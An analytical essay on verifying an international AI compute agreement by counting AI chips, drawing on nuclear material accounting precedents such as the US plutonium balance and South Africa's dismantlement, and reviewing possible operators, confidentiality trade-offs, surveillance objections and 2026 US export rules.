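*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one team member, estimates a risk of about 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal, or gets far enough ahead to force the two governments to respond. It also says that the chance of either government attempting a large covert project may be low. Together, these views are hard to reconcile with the expectation that such a project would fall far behind. If the chance of an attempt were 40%, half of all attempts would have to succeed to produce a 20% risk. The estimate probably gives a lot of weight to leaks, unexpected algorithms or a hidden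 stock near the top of the range.

A colleague puts a higher probability on another danger, estimating about a 50% chance that the deal itself will break down or seriously weaken within ten years. The essay treats this as the bigger risk because it rates the likely outcomes as only slightly better than those of a successful covert project.

The longer a secret project takes, the more likely it is to be discovered before it finishes. Suppose other governments have a 10% chance of discovering it each year. A ten-year project would then have a 35% chance of escaping detection, and a five-year project would have a 59% chance. If the yearly chance of discovery were 20%, the figures would be 11% and 33%. A larger hidden stock therefore lets a cheat finish sooner and leaves less time for discovery, although it also takes more sites and more people to run.

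AI Futures Project hopes that the chance of discovery will rise during the deal. It wants to speed up two technologies in particular: reliable lie detectors, and AI auditors that can inspect a secret facility without revealing its other secrets. In the scenario, these help convince both governments by 2040 that no covert project exists. Neither technology is ready, and the group acknowledges that lie detectors would have downsides. If the technologies arrived late or didn't work, the governments would have little evidence beyond the chip count and ordinary intelligence when deciding whether to continue.

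## Who would run the count, and why states and companies might resist it

Governments that rely on a chip count have to trust whoever compiles it, and no organisation has that job yet. The closest precedent is nuclear material accounting, which governments and international inspectors have used for decades to track plutonium and enriched uranium.

### The missing American plutonium

Nuclear accountants start with the records. They add up everything a country has made or received, then subtract everything it has used, sent away or thrown out. The result is the amount that should be left. Staff then measure what is really there, and any shortfall is the "material unaccounted for":

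material unaccounted for = receipts − recorded removals − measured stock

The American government calls this an inventory difference, and its own is large. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), the government made or acquired 111.7 tonnes of plutonium and recorded removing 14.0 tonnes, mostly as waste or in weapons and tests. After a small adjustment for classified transactions and rounding, 97.8 tonnes should have been left. The stock was 95.4 tonnes, so 2.4 tonnes were missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so the missing amount would be enough for about 300.

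Most of the missing plutonium is probably in waste. In 1994, 2.8 tonnes were missing, but workers clearing out old plants at Rocky Flats and Hanford later recovered 0.4 tonnes. The U.S. Department of Energy attributes another 0.8 tonnes to waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s. By 2009 it estimated that its waste contained 9.7 tonnes of plutonium, although its accounts showed only 7.8 tonnes. The extra 1.9 tonnes would explain most of the gap.

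Another estimate, from *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, doesn't fit as well. It puts the amount thrown away at about 12.7 tonnes, 4.9 tonnes more than the accounts show. That excess is twice the amount missing, so if the estimate is right, the reactors must also have made more plutonium than anyone recorded.

The missing 2.4 tonnes are about 2% of everything the government made or acquired. A chip count that missed 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2026, roughly 52 million H100e, would leave more than a million H100e unaccounted for.

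### Checking South Africa's declaration

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and opened its nuclear sites to the IAEA in 1991. Inspectors had to work out whether the highly enriched uranium the country declared was all it had ever made.

The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes 22 missions and more than 150 site inspections in just under two years. The inspectors found that the amount of uranium-235 (the kind that bombs need) going into each of two enrichment plants didn't match the amount coming out.

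The inspectors gave priority to the pilot plant, which had made the bomb material. They reviewed many thousands of operating records, including some from periods when the plant was shut down, and technical reports about unusual chemical losses in its machinery. These records and reports explained much of the discrepancy. The inspectors also estimated how much the plant could have produced, and the IAEA concluded that the declared amount was consistent with both calculations. In September 1993 the agency was only starting to investigate the discrepancy at the other plant, which was designed to make fuel for power stations.

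The agency didn't publish the amounts, because it needs the consent of its board or the country concerned to do so, and outsiders had to make their own estimates. Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, put the stock at 731 kilograms, give or take 24, with a further discrepancy equal to about two bombs' worth of material. An outsider could still be this uncertain after two years of inspections.

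South Africa had never recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into its weapons programme, because officials thought of it as ordinary metal. It had also destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by 23 March 1993, the day before its president told the world about the bombs. The inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining archive after three months, since it could help someone else build a bomb.

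In an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, an IAEA inspector recalls that the agency was only then learning to check whether declarations were complete. A declaration is correct if everything on it exists, and complete if nothing has been left off. South Africa could show inspectors hundreds of kilograms of uranium in a safe, which was good evidence that its declaration was correct but not that it was complete. For chips, random checks test whether a register is correct, while factory records are the main test of whether it is complete.

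### What carries over to chips

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium. Plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in sludge, so every measurement has an error, and thousands of small errors can add up to tonnes. Chips are separate items, and each is either present or missing, so nobody can get an extra one by taking a little from each of the others. If 1,000 chips are missing, a good ledger lists the identifier of each one to look for.

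A hidden stock of chips also loses its value faster than a hidden stock of plutonium. Most AI chips will break or become obsolete within a decade, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

But nuclear inspectors had advantages that chip inspectors wouldn't. Until the mid-1960s the American government owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, whereas private companies own most AI chips. Nuclear stocks also changed more slowly. America's plutonium stock shrank by 4% in the 15 years to 2009, while the world's stock of AI chips has been growing 2.6-fold a year. If inspectors spent 22 months on a chip count, as the IAEA had spent on South Africa by September 1993, there would be nearly six times as much computing power at the end as at the start.

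South Africa also wanted the inspectors to succeed. It had given up its bombs and let the inspectors into every site they asked to see, including closed ones. A chip count, by contrast, would have to work with governments that are still competing.

### Who could run it

The table compares three possible operators.

| Operator | Records it could demand | Who would distrust the result |
|---|---|---|
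| The US government | Those of American chip designers and cloud companies, and of foreign companies that need its export licences | China, and American allies to a lesser degree |
| A joint US–Chinese body | Those that each government makes its own companies hand over | Each side, if the other can block inspections, and countries that have no seat |
| An international agency | Those that member states agree to provide | Any government that wants to see the figures for itself |

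The United States could start the count. American companies design most of the world's AI chips and own most of its AI computing power. Its export rules also apply to foreign companies that never dealt with the original seller. But it can't make Huawei or SMIC hand over their records. Export papers show only where a seller said the chips were going, and in the Supermicro case that was allegedly a lie. China also has no reason to believe an American count of American chips.

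An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign policy, outlined a body that two governments would run jointly. Each country's laws would require its laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that are hard to tamper with. A joint secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, it could ask to visit. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what would happen after one.

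If each side can refuse inspections, a side that is cheating can avoid them. The agreement could instead give each side a fixed number of inspections a year that the other must accept. Many chips are also in countries like Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments would not have signed. The article acknowledges that a real system would need to include those countries.

An international agency could include those countries from the start. It couldn't give Nvidia orders, but governments can do that for it. Companies already use US Commerce Department forms to report certain nuclear-related activities for an international agency, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). A similar form for chips would be easy to write.

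Confidentiality would be the agency's difficulty. The IAEA reported that South Africa's figures were consistent without disclosing them. A government judging whether its rival could be hiding 200,000 chips or two million would probably want the actual figures, and the rival might refuse to join an agency that shared them.

A joint body is probably the best place to start an agreement, since the United States and China most need to convince each other. An agency could take over later and bring in more countries. Both would depend on records the United States can already demand, so an American count would be useful preparation even if nobody else trusted it.

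### Secrets, targets and money

Companies would object first to revealing trade secrets, such as TSMC's yields and Nvidia's customer list. A cryptographic commitment would keep TSMC's records hidden from the public, but inspectors checking for unrecorded chips need to know the yield. The best remedy is probably to let inspectors study the production records inside the plant and leave with only the count and their conclusion.

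An article in War on the Rocks argues that the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Such checks would reassure companies more than a promise of confidentiality would, though the article says it is conjecture whether such a system could withstand a determined government.

Military and intelligence agencies have stronger reasons to keep inspectors out, because a cluster that trains commercial models may also analyse intercepted messages. One remedy is managed access, in which inspectors see only what they need. They might count covered racks and test a few chips without learning what the chips are used for.

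If a government won't accept even that, inspectors could count the chips as they enter the site and check that none leave. The other side would then have to assume that the chips inside could be training anything. If each government kept 100,000 H100e in closed sites, each could secretly carry out a training run of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 16-bit precision, more than twice the size of Grok 4's training run. Such an exemption would be compatible with a rule against overtaking the other side, but not with a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

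An enemy could also use a full register to plan missile strikes or sabotage, and a hacker who stole it would learn the addresses of billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The register would add little risk for the largest sites, because many of them are already on Epoch AI's public map. To protect the smaller ones, a government could commit to the full list but reveal an address only when inspectors picked that site for a visit. The inspectors would still learn most of the list over several years, unless chips moved.

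The direct cost seems manageable. If the count employed 2,000 people at $250,000 each per year, including travel and equipment, it would cost $500 million a year, about as much as building a 42-megawatt data centre without servers. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guesses that regulating chips along the lines of Plan A would raise their price by a few percent. He also says that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, a 3% rise would cancel out about one month's fall.

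Delays could cost more than the inspectors' salaries. A cloud company loses money whenever an inspector takes a server offline or a shipment waits for approval, and small owners have fewer chips over which to spread the cost of paperwork. A fee on each new chip could pay for the inspectors and compensate owners for lost time.

### What Taiwan and other suppliers stand to lose

Other countries depend on TSMC, which gives them a reason to care about Taiwan's security. Taiwan would worry that a count run by the United States and China could give Chinese officials a detailed view of TSMC's plants, under a deal that Taiwan had no part in negotiating. South Korea would have similar concerns about its memory factories.

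The suppliers could ask for seats on the governing body and for inspectors from countries that don't compete with them. China objects to international bodies that treat Taiwan as a state, but this needn't rule out inspections there, since the IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades without recognising it as a state.

Countries will probably also want something in return for joining. Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, would give middle powers a share of the world's computing power. This might persuade countries that buy chips. Taiwan is likely to care more about its security and TSMC's sales, which a promise of computing power wouldn't protect.

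### Does better checking expose more secrets?

The War on the Rocks article opens with a dispute from 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

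Each government chose its number of inspections by deciding how much uncertainty it could live with and how much spying it would put up with, not by calculation. If one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year had been a bomb, three inspections chosen at random would have had a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 14% chance.

The article argues that AI makes this old problem worse. An inspector with better software can learn more from the same records, which helps to catch cheats but also exposes more about honest activity. From a series of harmless-looking reports, an inspector might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could put its chips to military use. The other side can also store the reports and analyse them again with the AI systems available five years later. If the inspected country responds by sharing less, more uncertainty remains,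 and opponents of the agreement at home can cite that to demand more checks.

This argument was written about monitoring training runs, and a count requires much less disclosure. A single national total would reveal little, because Epoch AI already publishes estimates by company. A register of every site, updated every 90 days, would reveal more. If 40,000 chips left a commercial data centre and turned up at a site near a weapons laboratory, the other side would learn something it probably couldn't have learned from a satellite.

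A count faces the same pressure for more checks. If critics want inspectors to rule out a false-entry rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, the inspectors need about ten times as many checks and must get into more small and secret sites. Each visit gives them another chance to see something they shouldn't.

However, some improvements reveal much less than others. In the earlier example, better production figures more than halved the largest possible hidden stock without any inspections of data centres. Those figures would come from chip makers, and figures for chips sold three years ago are of little use to a competitor or a military. Inspectors should therefore get as much as they can from factory records before asking for more access to sensitive sites. This doesn't remove the trade-off, and it works badly where the most sensitive information is about the factory itself, as with SMIC.

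The article also concedes that no method of checking can give a country a reason to agree to a count. A country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent would give something up by letting its rival see what it was doing. It may refuse for that reason, even if inspectors could guarantee that they would learn nothing else.

### The surveillance objection

Some critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". They feared that a government able to locate every AI chip would end up watching everyone who owned a computer.

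Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that governments already regulate ordinary goods this way. American makers of Xanax, an anxiety drug that can be addictive, have to register and accept inspections, as do the pharmacies that buy it. The pharmacies also record each sale to a patient in a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply still costs about $14. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they haven't turned the country into a police state. He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them. He expects the chip industry to go from about as regulated as the average American industry to more heavily regulated than 95% of them.

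He also points out that the US government introduced several similar rules in January 2026 with almost no public protest. They require chip makers to check who their customers are, and who their customers' customers are, before certain sales.

Alexander accepts that Plan A would restrict freedom. It would stop companies from training new models whose weights anyone can download, and it might tax or limit consumer hardware if there were ever enough of it to matter. Counting chips requires neither measure, so someone who opposes both could still support it.

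His reply is convincing for a count of large data centres. An H100 costs as much as a car, and few people will feel watched if Google has to list its chips. The comparison with Xanax is less comforting for small owners, since the system for tracking it keeps a file on every patient. That system also tolerates losses that a chip count couldn't. A few stolen boxes of pills don't endanger a country, but under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would have to worry about any cluster above 16 H100e. Finding those clusters would take informants, police work and access to electricity records, so the critics' objection gets stronger as the limit on hidden training gets lower.

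### What the law requires in late 2026

No country requires a full count, but several American rules already produce some of the data. These rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls.

One of the January rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), lets companies apply to sell certain chips to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an applicant must tell the government how many units of the chip it wants to sell have been shipped for use in the United States. Outsiders can only estimate such numbers. But the rule covers only chips that companies want to sell to China, and only the American government receives the figures.

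Another rule could improve the factory ledger. Since January 2025, chip factories and packaging plants have had to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance by showing that an approved company designed it. To do that, they need to know who really designed the chip. TSMC lacked that information when Huawei got dies through Sophgo.

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

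"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic, that is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. That many chips could do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year of 16-bit training, a little under half the compute used to train GPT-4. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between connected sites.

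Suppliers are also expected to collect and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). These records would help a count link chips with their real users, which sales records alone can't do. A data centre that was already serving such customers has until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

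The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might divert them. Companies with American headquarters don't need a licence if the shipments are reported, but law firms disagree about who must report them. Morrison Foerster says the exporter must, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipient must do so every month. Either way, the reports would give the government a regular record of chips entering a region where smugglers have been active.

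The rule may not survive in its current form, because someone could challenge the Bureau's authority in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau previously said its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a new law to cover it. The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, producing records for many more countries.

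Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would help a count more than any of these. It would make the Bureau require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location. This would produce location data for individual chips after their sale, though not for the majority that stay in the United States. According to Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Act in 2026, and senators added a version to their annual defence bill.

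Other governments are starting to ask for data too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could compare those figures with each other and with the American reports on exports to Malaysia.

None of these rules gives China information about American chips, or the United States information about chips made in China. Getting that information would require an agreement between them. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, Axios reported. They could use it to settle which chips to count and on what date, without revealing any secrets, though the dialogue itself doesn't produce data for a count.
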